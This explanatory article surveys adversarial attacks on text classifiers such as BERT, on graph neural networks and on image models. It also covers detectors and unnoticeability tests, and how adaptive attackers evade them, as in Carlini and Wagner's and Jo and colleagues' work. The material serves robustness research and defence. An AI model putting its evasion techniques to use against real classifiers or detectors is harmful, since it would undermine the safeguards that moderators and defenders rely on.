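The first column must leave out the students who could not tell, because 50% and 72% add up to more than 100%. If each student judged one pair per attack, the 50% for BERT-Attack rests on only about nine answers. The other two columns are more informative. Most students could not tell which paper BERT-Attack had altered, and hardly any found the altered paragraph. Someone looking for misspellings could find them easily but might otherwise miss them.

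In one example, BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". The sentence still reads just as well, and only someone who knows what the paper is about could tell that it is wrong.

Language models can also rewrite the text. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), 349 people judged how realistically a statement followed from a three-sentence summary of the original. Statements rewritten by people seemed less realistic than the originals, but those rewritten by a language model did not. The researchers discarded 70 of the 293 human rewrites for this reason and none of the model's. Participants were not looking for tampering, so the study does not measure how often people detect it. Still, the nine attacks in the 2023 survey date from 2021 or earlier, and readers may well catch fewer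 than 60% of the changes a good language model makes.

### Why normalising characters works

Software can undo many of the changes that readers cannot see. It does this by normalising the text, which means converting different encodings of the same character into one standard form. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, defines two kinds of equivalence for this purpose (*Data interference*, 2025). Canonical equivalence covers encodings that should always look and behave the same, such as "é" stored as one character or as an "e" plus an accent. Compatibility equivalence covers characters with the same abstract meaning but a different appearance, such as an ordinary 2 and a superscript 2.

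Neither kind covers the Latin and Cyrillic "a", which are different letters. A normaliser needs a table of look-alikes for those, and the Unicode Consortium publishes one, as *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) notes. It can simply delete most zero-width characters. If $N$ stands for all these steps, $x$ for the original text and $x'$ for the altered one, the attack fails whenever

$$N(x') = N(x)$$

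because the model $f$ then receives the same input in both cases and gives the same answer. Nobody has to detect anything. This works because the attacker's options come from a known list, and because the characters an English text loses rarely matter.

Deleting or replacing suspicious characters does not always work. Control characters that reverse the reading order can make scrambled text display correctly, so deleting them leaves the text scrambled. Replacing all Cyrillic letters would damage Russian text, and deleting all invisible joiners would break some scripts and emoji. Tables of look-alike characters may also miss some. Language models can recognise many look-alikes and recover the original character, but *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found some that popular models did not recognise.

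An odd character is also weak evidence of an attack. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, a study of software for detecting AI-written text, Shill (2026) points out that ordinary human writing picks up invisible characters too.

### Detecting rare words

Normalisation does not help against word substitutions, because a substitute such as "horrific" is an ordinary word. One way to detect substitutions relies on synonyms tending to be rarer than the words they replace. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) tested an attack called PWWS on film reviews and found that the new words were about twelve times rarer in the training data than the old ones, averaged on a logarithmic scale.

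Their detector, FGWS, works in four steps.

1. Count how often each word occurs in the model's training data.
2. Select the words in the new text $X$ that are rarer than a chosen threshold.
3. Replace each of them with its most common synonym or near-synonym, if that is more frequent. This gives a second text, $X'$.
4. Flag the text if the model's confidence in its original answer $y$ falls by more than a second threshold $\gamma$, that is, if $f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma$.

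In one example, the PWWS attack changed "smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and the model classified the altered text as negative with 56.3% confidence. When the FGWS detector restored "smart" and "sweet", the model's confidence in "negative" fell to 0.1%, and this large drop revealed the attack. Replacing a rare word in a genuine review would usually cause a much smaller drop.

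On long film reviews, FGWS caught between 76% and 92% of altered texts, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged about 9% of clean ones. Readers did worse, catching 60% and wrongly flagging 21%, although the texts and attacks were different. FGWS is much less effective when the replacement words are common, as they often are when a language model picks them.

### Measuring distance from normal text

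*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) presents RDE, a detector that uses the model's internal representation of a text. Just before a classifier such as BERT chooses a label, it condenses the text into a list of 768 numbers. RDE learns where normal texts usually lie in the space of these numbers.

1. Run the normal training texts through the classifier and record each text's list of numbers.
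2. Compress each list to 100 numbers that keep most of the variation.
3. For each class $k$, calculate the average position $\mu_k$ and a matrix $\Sigma_k$ that describes how the texts spread around it, leaving out extreme examples that would distort both.
4. Compress the new text's list in the same way to get $z$, and calculate its distance from the class:

$$d_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^T\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k)$$

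The detector flags a text with a large distance because such a text would be unlikely among normal texts. The matrix $\Sigma_k^{-1}$ gives a deviation less weight in directions where normal texts vary more. A deviation of 2 adds 4 to the distance if normal texts have a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, but only 0.25 if their standard deviation is 4.

RDE does not depend on rare words. Against BAE on film reviews, it reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.71 for FGWS. It did worse on SST-2, a set of reviews with a median length of 16 words, where its AUROC for BERT was between 0.81 and 0.88.

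Yoo and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about RDE. Partial knowledge lowered its AUROC by about 3 to 6 points. Attackers with full access to the model could evade RDE, but their texts became less grammatical and less fluent. Yoo and colleagues conclude that human inspectors would notice, which is plausible, but they measured grammar and fluency with software and did not test readers.

### Text detection in 2025 and 2026

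Newer detectors score very well on the standard tests. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing language model trained to spot words swapped in by another model. The detector hides the five most suspicious words and checks how much the classifier's confidence changes. It needs no examples of attacks and no access to the classifier's internals. Its AUROC ranged from 0.965 to 0.989 and was the highest of the compared methods in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and attack. All the attacks substituted words to fool BERT classifiers, and none was designed to evade the detector.

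Detectors can do much worse when someone targets them directly. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) altered texts to set off three detectors, including FGWS, while the classifier still gave the right answer. An attacker would do this to make moderators stop trusting the detector. The detectors' average accuracy fell by 20 to 71 points, depending on the detector and dataset. Rusert counts these detections as errors even though the texts were altered, which is reasonable if a detector's job is to catch changes that fool the model. A simple check of the classifier's confidence restored much of the lost accuracy.

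Broad comparisons of text defences are also recent. Wang and Lin (2025) still found a lack of benchmarks that test these defences across many datasets, models and tasks, and built one in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*.

### Shared language

Some altered text is hard to judge because the reader has to know what it should say, not because text is discrete. A fluent reader can tell that "odoriferous romantic comedy" is strange without seeing the original. Fluency is not enough to catch a change from "implicit" to "explicit", which requires knowing what that particular paper is supposed to say. This is closer to the position of someone inspecting a graph, since few inspectors know which links a graph should contain as well as readers know their language.

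## How is "unnoticeable" measured on a graph?

People can't reliably judge an altered graph by eye, so researchers who design graph attacks use numerical tests instead. They call an attack unnoticeable if the altered graph passes the test. The tests have become more elaborate since 2018, but most measure only one feature of the graph, and an attack can do damage by changing others.

### Counting the changes

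The simplest test is the perturbation budget, which an attack meets if it changes few enough edges and attributes. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) still defines the attacker's limit this way. Even when Nettack could change only one edge per target in the citation network Cora, a close relative of Cora-ML, it made an ordinary GCN misclassify about 30% of the targets. The GCN had classified all the targets correctly before the attack, but they were deliberately chosen to include nodes with few links and nodes it had classified with low confidence.

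Counting changes also ignores where they are. Most nodes in real graphs have few links, so a small budget can cut many of them off from all their original neighbours, as Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. A budget of 5% on Cora allows 263 changes, and the attacker can make them anywhere. Nettack's usual limit for one victim, the victim's number of links plus two, has the same problem. A node with two links can lose both and gain two false ones within its limit of four changes.

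### Nettack's test of the degree distribution

Zügner and colleagues therefore gave Nettack a second condition, based on node degree, which is the number of links a node has. They argued that two networks with very different degree distributions are easy to tell apart. In many networks the distribution roughly follows a power law, so the share of nodes with degree $d$ is roughly proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$. A larger $\alpha$ means fewer well-connected nodes.

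The test first estimates $\alpha$ from the $n$ nodes with at least $d_{\min}$ links:

$$\alpha \approx 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-1/2}}$$

It does this for the original graph, for the altered graph and for both lists of degrees combined. It then asks how much better two separate power laws fit the lists than a single shared one. If $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of a list under its own fitted power law, the statistic is

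$$\Lambda = 2\,\big[\ell(\text{original}) + \ell(\text{altered}) - \ell(\text{combined})\big]$$

The log-likelihood printed in the Nettack paper adds a term that a falling power law has to subtract. With the sign corrected and $d_{\min}-1/2$ as the lower limit throughout, most terms cancel and leave

$$\Lambda = 2\,\big[n_0\ln(\alpha_0-1) + n_1\ln(\alpha_1-1) - (n_0+n_1)\ln(\alpha_c-1)\big]$$

where 0, 1 and $c$ stand for the original, altered and combined lists.

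Suppose a small graph has eight nodes with two or more links each, and $d_{\min}=2$. An attacker adds a link between two of the nodes that have degree 2.

| List | Degrees | Sum of logarithms | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 6.29 | 2.27 |
| Altered | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 7.10 | 2.13 |
| Combined | all sixteen | 13.39 | 2.19 |

These values give $\Lambda \approx 0.06$. An ordinary significance test would count the two lists as different only if $\Lambda$ were above 3.84, a value that two independent samples from the same power law exceed 5% of the time. Zügner and colleagues were more worried about missing a manipulated graph than about raising a false alarm, so they set the limit at 0.004, which such samples exceed 95% of the time. Nettack would reject this link because 0.06 is above that limit.

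The same link has a smaller effect in a larger graph. In a graph of 2,000 nodes with the same proportions, it gives a $\Lambda$ of about 0.0003. Up to three links of this kind would stay within Nettack's limit, and about 120 would stay within the ordinary limit.

The test is less strict than its 95% figure suggests, because that figure applies to independent samples. The original and altered graphs share nearly all their degrees, and an unaltered graph compared with itself always scores zero. The power law is also a questionable assumption. Bessi's *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions* (2015) designed the comparison for data that follow a power law, but *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) disputes that many networks do. The formula for $\alpha$ comes from *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), where it is an approximation for a large minimum value, but many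 papers in a citation network have only one or two links.

A more basic problem is that degrees don't show which nodes are linked. In a simple example from Gosch and colleagues, nodes A and B belong to one class, C and D belong to another, and the links are A–B and C–D. Replacing these with A–D and C–B leaves every degree unchanged, so $\Lambda$ is exactly zero, but both links now join different classes. Repeating such swaps could turn a homophilous graph into one where most links cross classes. *Blackknife* (2026) describes an attack that preserves the degree of every target and so leaves the degree distribution unchanged.

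Zügner and colleagues found that the test hardly hindered Nettack. They saw this as a strength of the attack, since it could stay unnoticeable and still work. It is also a reason to doubt the test, because a limit that barely weakens the attack rules out few harmful changes.

### A rule for added words

Nettack can change attributes too, which in a citation network means adding words to a paper's record or removing them. Removing a word is always allowed, because it creates no new combination. Adding one is allowed only if it fits the words already there. Let $S_u$ be the set of words in paper $u$. Let $E_{ij}$ be 1 if words $i$ and $j$ occur together in any paper and 0 if not, and let $d_j$ be the number of words with which $j$ ever occurs. Word $i$ passes if

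$$\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} > \sigma$$

with $\sigma$ set at half the highest value that any word could reach.

Suppose a paper has three words, which occur with 4, 5 and 100 other words. A word that occurs with all three would score $(1/4+1/5+1/100)/3 \approx 0.153$, and the limit is half of that, about 0.077. A word that occurs only with the first scores 0.083 and passes, while one that occurs only with the third scores 0.003 and fails, because the third occurs with so many words that it is weak evidence of what belongs in this paper.

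With the rule, the words Nettack added most often to papers on neural networks included "probabilistic" and "bayesian". Without it, they included "david", which had not appeared in any neural-network paper in the data.

However, a trained model can find many of the changes that the rule misses. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025) turned the rule into a suspicion score and tested it on altered attributes in Cora. Its AUROC was 0.72 to 0.77 for changes made by Metattack and 0.52 to 0.63 for those made by RWCS, another attack. A model trained on the altered attributes alone reached about 0.94 for Metattack and 0.77 to 0.94 for RWCS. Jo and colleagues also note that some attacks write fractions into tables that otherwise contain only zeros and ones, so a simple search would find the changes.

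### Comparing degrees and clustering

*Structack* (Hussain, Duricic and colleagues, 2021) uses a test that does not assume a power law. The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the share of nodes in each graph that have at most a given number of links, and takes the largest gap across all such numbers. In the eight-node example, three nodes have at most two links before the change and one does afterwards, so the gap is 2/8 = 0.25. With only eight nodes in each graph, the gap would have to reach 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, so the link that fails Nettack's test easily passes this one.

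Hussain and colleagues applied the KS test to degrees and to clustering coefficients. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are themselves linked. A node with four neighbours has six such pairs, so if two of those pairs are linked, the coefficient is 1/3. False links between distant parts of a graph tend to lower the coefficient. An attack counted as unnoticeable if neither test found a significant difference.

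They tried each attack at rates from 0.1% to 20% of the edges. The table gives the highest rate that passed both tests.

| Attack | Cora | Political blogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | 2.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| DICE (cuts links within classes, adds links between them) | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| PGD (uses the model's gradients to choose edges) | 7.5% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Metattack | 1% | 0.4% | did not finish |
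| Structack (links dissimilar nodes with few connections) | 0.75–1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Structack's low limit on Cora follows almost directly from how the test works. In a graph of 2,485 papers, the gap must reach about 0.039 to be significant, so about 96 papers have to move past the same degree. An attack can do that with 48 false links, or about 1% of the total, by joining pairs of papers that have only one link each. In PubMed, with 19,717 papers, a gap of about 0.014 is significant. Whether these tests detect a given rate of changes therefore depends partly on the size of the graph.

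The tests also don't track how much harm an attack does. At a perturbation rate of 5% on Cora, random links lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to 80.6%, while PGD lowered it to 75.2%. Yet the tests flagged random links at a lower perturbation rate than PGD. The limit is much lower for Metattack, which passed on Cora-ML only up to 1%, while experiments commonly use a budget of 5%.

Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a graph with its original is impractical when the network keeps changing. For such networks, *LoReTTA* (2025) still requires the attacker to preserve degrees, but also requires false links to join recently active nodes.

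### The case for homophily

Neither degrees nor clustering coefficients take account of what the nodes are like. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* proposes comparing how well nodes match their neighbours. It defines the homophily of a node $u$ as

$$h_u = \cos\Big(X_u,\ \sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\Big)$$

where $X_u$ contains the node's attributes and $N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Say a node has attributes (1, 0) and its neighbours have (1, 0) and (1, 1), and all neighbours have equally many links. Their sum points along (2, 1), and $h_u$ is 0.89. A new neighbour with attributes (0, 3) changes the direction to (2, 4), and $h_u$ falls to 0.45. An attack is homophily-unnoticeable if the distribution of these values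 across the graph shifts by no more than a set amount.

The argument for this criterion comes from attacks that inject nodes. The attacker can choose the new nodes' attributes freely, and the most damaging choices tend to make them unlike their neighbours. An attack can therefore stay within its limits on added nodes and links and still leave a cluster of conspicuously mismatched nodes. A defence that cuts links between dissimilar nodes then removes most of the damage. Against one injection attack on Cora, the best defence of this type kept 83.1% accuracy, compared with 85.7% on the clean graph. When the attack also had to keep injected nodes similar to their neighbours, accuracy fell to 52.6%.

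This makes homophily a better test than degree for injected nodes, because it matches something that real defences check. The 2022 paper presents it as a supplement to the existing limits, though. Gosch and colleagues point out that preserving homophily hardly restricts attacks on existing edges, because these attacks barely change the homophily distribution. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) still uses the criterion, but reports that the 2022 method preserves homophily less well when attributes are discrete, such as lists of words.

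The 2022 paper also suggests using defences as a test, so that an attack approximately meets the criterion if a homophily-based defence fails to stop it. This comes close to defining "unnoticeable" as whatever a particular detector misses.

### When the right answer changes

All these tests assume that a small, inconspicuous change does not alter a node's correct class. People can check this for images, but Gosch and colleagues could check it for graphs only by generating the graphs from known rules, which let them calculate the best possible answer.

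Their synthetic graphs had 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. Two nodes of the same class had a 0.63% chance of being linked, and two nodes of different classes had a 0.15% chance. These probabilities give a node about as many same-class and different-class links as in Cora. Attributes came from two overlapping bell curves, one per class. The researchers then added a new node and calculated its most likely class from its attributes and its links to the labelled nodes.

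The two probabilities determine how easily that class can change. Each link to a class multiplies the odds that the node belongs to it by about 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. If a node has three links to class A, one to class B and uninformative attributes, the odds are 4.2², or about 18 to 1, for A. Two more links to B make the classes equally likely, and a third makes the odds 4.2 to 1 for B, so the best possible classifier with the same information would switch to B.

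Gosch and colleagues measured how often this happens when an attacker adds links to nodes in the other class. The columns differ in how accurately the attributes alone identify a node's class.

| Links added | Attributes alone 68% accurate | Attributes alone 93% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% |
| The node's number of links plus 2 | 99.4% | 51.7% |

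The last row is Nettack's usual budget. With weak attributes, using all of it to add links to the other class changes the best prediction for almost every node, so a model may be right to change its prediction after such an attack. Gosch and colleagues use the term "over-robustness" for keeping the old prediction when the best one has changed. Over-robustness accounted for 30% of a GCN's measured robustness when the attributes alone gave 59% accuracy and the attacker could add as many links as the node already had.

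The objection is serious for studies of robustness, but it needs to be applied carefully to real graphs. In the synthetic graphs, the "true class" means the most likely class given the data. In Cora, a paper about neural networks is still about neural networks however many false citations someone adds. The false citations change the evidence for its class, and how fast they do so depends on how much information the links add to the text. Gosch and colleagues could not calculate the best answer for real graphs, so they could not measure over-robustness there directly.

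Whether false links change the right answer also matters less for detection. If three false links make class B the best guess, a classifier that answers B has made no avoidable mistake, but a detector that flags the three links is still correct. Detection scores should therefore count all false links, including those that change the right answer.

### Attacks adjusted to the tests

Jo and colleagues studied an attacker who knows which test the defender will use. They took four existing measures: Nettack's likelihood-ratio test on degrees, and KS tests on degrees, clustering and homophily. For each measure, they used PGD to generate four times as many candidate false links in Cora as the budget allowed, then selected the ones that raised the measure least.

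The adjusted attacks scored 64% to 100% lower than the original ones on the four measures, and at least 97% lower on three of them. Their effect on the model's accuracy shrank by at most two percentage points, and the attacks adjusted to avoid the clustering test and the likelihood-ratio test did slightly more damage than the originals. At least with this attack on this graph, an attacker could therefore avoid these tests and keep almost all of the attack's effect.

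The measures also reacted late. As Jo and colleagues added false links one at a time, the scores stayed near zero until the false links equaled 5% to 12% of the graph's original links. None of the four measures became significant at the 5% level until false links reached at least 10% of the original number, which is more than 500 in Cora. Nettack changes only a handful of links per victim, which would be far below that threshold.

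The second result is a slightly unfair measure of the likelihood-ratio test, because Jo and colleagues used the ordinary significance level, which corresponds to a limit of 3.84. Nettack's limit of 0.004 is almost a thousand times lower and may well have stopped the attack sooner. But in a live network, a few days of genuine new links could exceed such a strict limit.

### Defining noticeability by a detector

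As a replacement, Jo and colleagues propose HideNSeek, a three-step measure of how well a trained detector can pick out the false links.

1. Train an edge scorer, called LEO, on the altered graph, without telling it which links are false.
2. Let it score every link by how genuine the link looks.
3. Compare the scores with the true answers and calculate the AUROC.

Unlike a graph-wide statistic, the AUROC doesn't automatically shrink when false links are rare. At an attack rate of 2%, HideNSeek usually gave a clear signal where the older measures gave almost none. It was also harder to evade. On LastFMAsia, a social network, adapting the attack to the measure lowered HideNSeek's score, but the percentage drop was 85% smaller than for the next-best measure.

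LEO uses only the altered graph, which partly meets Zheng and colleagues' demand that unnoticeability depend on what a defender can observe. The final score still requires knowing which links are false, so researchers can use it to compare attacks, but a defender who suspects an attack can't compute it.

A high score also doesn't mean that a defender would find the false links quickly. When PGD adds false links equal to 10% of Cora's original links, its HideNSeek score is 0.874. The average false link therefore looks more suspicious than 87.4% of genuine links, but about 665 of Cora's 5,278 genuine links look even more suspicious. HideNSeek also can't score attacks that only delete links.

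LEO is a reasonable choice for a single detector to stand in for all of them, since it was the best of twelve edge scorers in 23 of 28 combinations of graph and attack. But much simpler models sometimes beat it. For PGD on Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages, LEO's AUROC was 0.880, while a model using only degrees reached 0.943. On Squirrel, a similar network, a model using clustering coefficients beat LEO by 0.955 to 0.926, and on LastFMAsia a homophily model won by 0.896 to 0.853. In these cases, HideNSeek understates how noticeable the attack would be to a defender using the simpler model. The winning models used the same properties as the older tests, so those properties can reveal false links when a model examines them edge by edge, even if the graph-wide distribution hides them.

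HideNSeek therefore gives a lower bound on how noticeable an attack is. A high score shows that at least one detector can separate the false links from the genuine ones, but a low score may only mean that LEO is the wrong detector for that graph. An attacker who designed an attack around LEO from the start could also lower the score further than in Jo and colleagues' main experiments, where the attacker only chose among links that PGD had already proposed.

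Researchers could reduce the problem by running several detectors and reporting the highest AUROC. "Unnoticeable" would still depend on the detectors available at the time, so the same attack could pass one year and fail the next. This is arguably appropriate for security, since defenders can use new detectors too. But scores from different years are comparable only if someone reruns the old attacks against the new detectors.

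## Why do detectors built for images not work directly on graphs?

Researchers developed many of the basic detection methods on images. Xu and colleagues explain that images became the standard case partly because they have a simpler structure than graphs. The resulting detectors depend on the structure of images, so most need substantial changes to work on graphs. These detectors are also much easier to evade than their original test scores suggest.

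In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten image detectors from seven papers. They first used a strong attack on the classifier alone, as if the attacker didn't know about the detector. They then attacked the classifier and the detector together, and defeated all ten detectors. Most of their tests used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

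### Training a second classifier

The most direct way to detect adversarial images is to generate some, label them as adversarial, and train a network to tell them from clean ones. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) does this by adding a class to the classifier, so a digit classifier has an eleventh class for adversarial images. Other methods train a separate binary classifier on either the images or the original classifier's internal activations.

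In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, the extra class caught 98.5% of adversarial images if the attacker didn't know about it. On CIFAR-10, it caught 70% but also flagged 40% of clean images. An attacker who took the detector into account always succeeded on MNIST, and the altered images were only about 10% further from the originals than without a detector. The network that takes activations as input caught 99% of images from two simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

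Carlini and Wagner rate using a second network to detect adversarial examples as the least effective of the approaches they tested. It is not surprising that an attacker who can fool one network can also fool two.

### Comparing distributions

Statistical detectors look for differences between adversarial and clean images as groups. One method is principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered from most to least variation across the training images. On MNIST, adversarial images contain far more of the last patterns, which hardly occur in clean digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the image, where pixels in clean digits are almost always zero and typical attacks leave small positive values. An attacker can evade this detector by leaving the border unchanged. The difference also disappears on CIFAR-10.

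Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two whole sets of inputs. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, give its squared value as

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[k(x,x')\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k(y,y')\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(x,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent clean inputs, $y$ and $y'$ are independent inputs from the set being tested, and $k$ measures how similar two inputs are. If both sets come from the same distribution, inputs are as similar across the sets as within them, so the result is zero.

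Suppose the clean inputs are the numbers 0 and 1, the new ones are 2 and 3, and $k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2}$. The similarity within each set is 0.368 and the average similarity across them is 0.101, so the estimate is 0.368 + 0.368 − 0.202 = 0.534. A permutation test then pools the four numbers and splits them in other ways to see how large the estimate gets by chance. The other two possible splits give −0.02 and −0.52. The original split gives the largest estimate, but with only three splits that would happen a third of the time by chance, so real tests need many more inputs.

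Grosse and colleagues found that 50 adversarial examples were often enough for the test to detect them. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack and found that the test failed on 100 MNIST images, and even on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) attribute this failure partly to the similarity function, which compared raw pixels and had not been tuned for the task. They got much better results by comparing features from inside a trained classifier.

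Even a perfect MMD test shows only that something is wrong with a set of inputs. It cannot identify the altered ones, which is why Grosse and colleagues added their extra class. Another detector, based on kernel density estimation, scores individual images by how close their activations are to those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals they came from.

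### Checking whether the answer is stable

A third family disturbs the image or the model slightly and checks whether the answer changes. Feature squeezing compares the model's answers for an image and for a simplified copy, for instance one with fewer colours or smoothed pixels. Dropout instead switches off random parts of the network. If $F_r(x)$ is the list of class probabilities in run $r$ of $L$ runs, the detector computes

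$$U(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|^2-\Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|^2$$

and flags the image if $U$ is above a threshold. $U$ is zero when all runs agree exactly, and grows as they diverge.

Carlini and Wagner tested a simple method, similar to feature squeezing, that replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 square. It corrected 80% of the adversarial images when they barely fooled the classifier and the attacker didn't expect blurring. An attacker who expected it could fool the classifier with changes no larger than before, because the blur acts like another layer of the network.

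Dropout, the most effective of the ten detectors, caught 75% of adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know about it. It still caught 60% when Carlini and Wagner first designed an attack to evade it, but their improved attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the improved attack needed changes about five times as large as those needed against an unprotected model, but people still couldn't see them.

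### Image detection in 2025 and 2026

Detecting adversarial images is still an unsolved problem. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences against adversarial images and others break them. The broken defences include thirteen from 2018 to 2020.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four standard detectors directly on three image datasets, and 97% to 100% of the adversarial images got past them. They then built a new detector, a second network that checks how strongly it supports the classifier's answer, and trained it on attacks aimed at itself. With about 5% of clean images wrongly rejected, it let through 51% to 57% of adversarial images when attacks could change each colour value by at most 8/255. When attacks were instead limited by the 2-norm, the straight-line distance between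 two images, about 95% got through on two datasets and 38% on the third.

The improvement came almost entirely from training against attacks on the detector. On CIFAR-10, the share of adversarial images that got through rose from 54% to 99.8% without that training. Other recent detectors also perform poorly against informed attackers. The one in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), used alone, had only about 21% to 23% robust accuracy against an attack on both classifier and detector, again with 5% false positives.

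Detectors can look much better in tests on ordinary attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports consistently high AUROCs on three datasets. *FeatureLens* (2025) trains small classifiers on image features and reports strong results on three standard attacks and a collection of ready-made adversarial images.

Detectors that examine many inputs at once are harder to evade. Zhou and colleagues replace MMD with two other measures, which compare how widely the inputs' features spread and how they react to noise. When an attack was designed to evade their test, the test still detected 82% of batches of 10 images and 99.8% of batches of 20. Every image in these batches was adversarial, and false alarms were held to 5%. Another approach monitors the sequence of queries that an attacker sends to a model while searching for an adversarial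 image. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack could beat its detector only by adding a lot of noise. The paper predicts that other attacks would also need a lot of noise, but nobody has tried them.

### How detection relates to robust classification

There is also a theoretical reason to distrust very high detection scores. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a sufficiently strong detector can be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose a detector accepts a clean input and labels it correctly, and also never accepts a wrong label for any altered version within a distance $\varepsilon$. The following classifier then withstands changes up to $\varepsilon/2$:

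1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, use its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within $\varepsilon/2$ for an input that it does accept, and use that label.

The search always finds an input, because the original is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered one. The input it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts a wrong label.

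The search would take far too long to be practical for images. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. A claim about detection at distance $\varepsilon$ should therefore be as surprising as the same claim about classification at $\varepsilon/2$. Of 14 published detectors he examined, 12 implied slow classifiers far better than any known at the time. One claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that distance.

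The proof works for any proper measure of distance, including the number of changed edges. A detector that handles any four changes to a node's links could therefore be turned into a classifier that withstands any two. The search may even be practical if the attacker can change only the victim node's own links, since in Cora-ML there are about 3.9 million ways to make up to two such changes. The argument also covers poisoning if we treat training on a graph and then classifying a node as one fixed procedure.

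However, the result doesn't guarantee a robust classifier for attacks that change a single edge. Half an edge is not a possible change, so a perfect detector of one-edge attacks implies only a classifier that is right on the unaltered graph. Similarly, a check digit can reveal that someone mistyped one digit of an account number without showing what the number should be. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust to $\varepsilon/2$ gives a slow detector for $\varepsilon$, but that proof needs an input halfway between the original and the altered one, and no graph lies between two that differ by one edge. Detection could therefore be much easier than robust classification for the smallest graph attacks, though the theorem doesn't show that it is.

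This check is harder to apply to published graph detectors. It requires true and false positive rates at a particular threshold, and Tramèr could not derive a useful bound from an AUROC alone. It also assumes that the correct label stays the same within the allowed distance, but Gosch and colleagues found that this assumption often fails in their synthetic graphs.

### Four assumptions that fail on graphs

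Many image detectors rely on changing an input slightly, for example by adding faint noise that leaves a photograph's content intact. Graphs have no equivalent of faint noise. Flipping each possible link in Cora-ML with a probability of only 0.1% would add about 3,900 false links, roughly half the number of genuine ones. Smoothing is also poorly suited to graphs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* that it works on images because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. In an adjacency matrix, however, which entries are neighbours depends on an arbitrary ordering of the nodes. The discreteness of graphs also made it harder to transfer attacks from images, but Wu and colleagues and others found ways around it.

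Tests such as MMD also assume independent inputs, but one false link in a graph can affect many nodes, whereas altering one photograph leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a false link joins two nodes that each have five other neighbours, each of those neighbours links to four more nodes, and all these nodes are distinct. In a two-layer GCN, the false link can change the output for 52 nodes. It gives both joined nodes an extra link, which changes their weight in their neighbours' sums, so the first layer can change the two nodes and their ten neighbours. The second layer can then pass the change on to the remaining 40 nodes.

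Gao and colleagues found that dependence between inputs is a problem even with images, for instance when an attacker makes several adversarial images from one original. This dependence pushed the permutation test's false positive rate above the intended 5%. They replaced the test's shuffling with the wild bootstrap, which uses random weights that are similar for inputs close together in a sequence. A graph has no such sequence, because nodes have many neighbours in no particular order. Its clean nodes also depend on each other, and two unaltered parts of a citation network may differ simply because their papers cover different topics.

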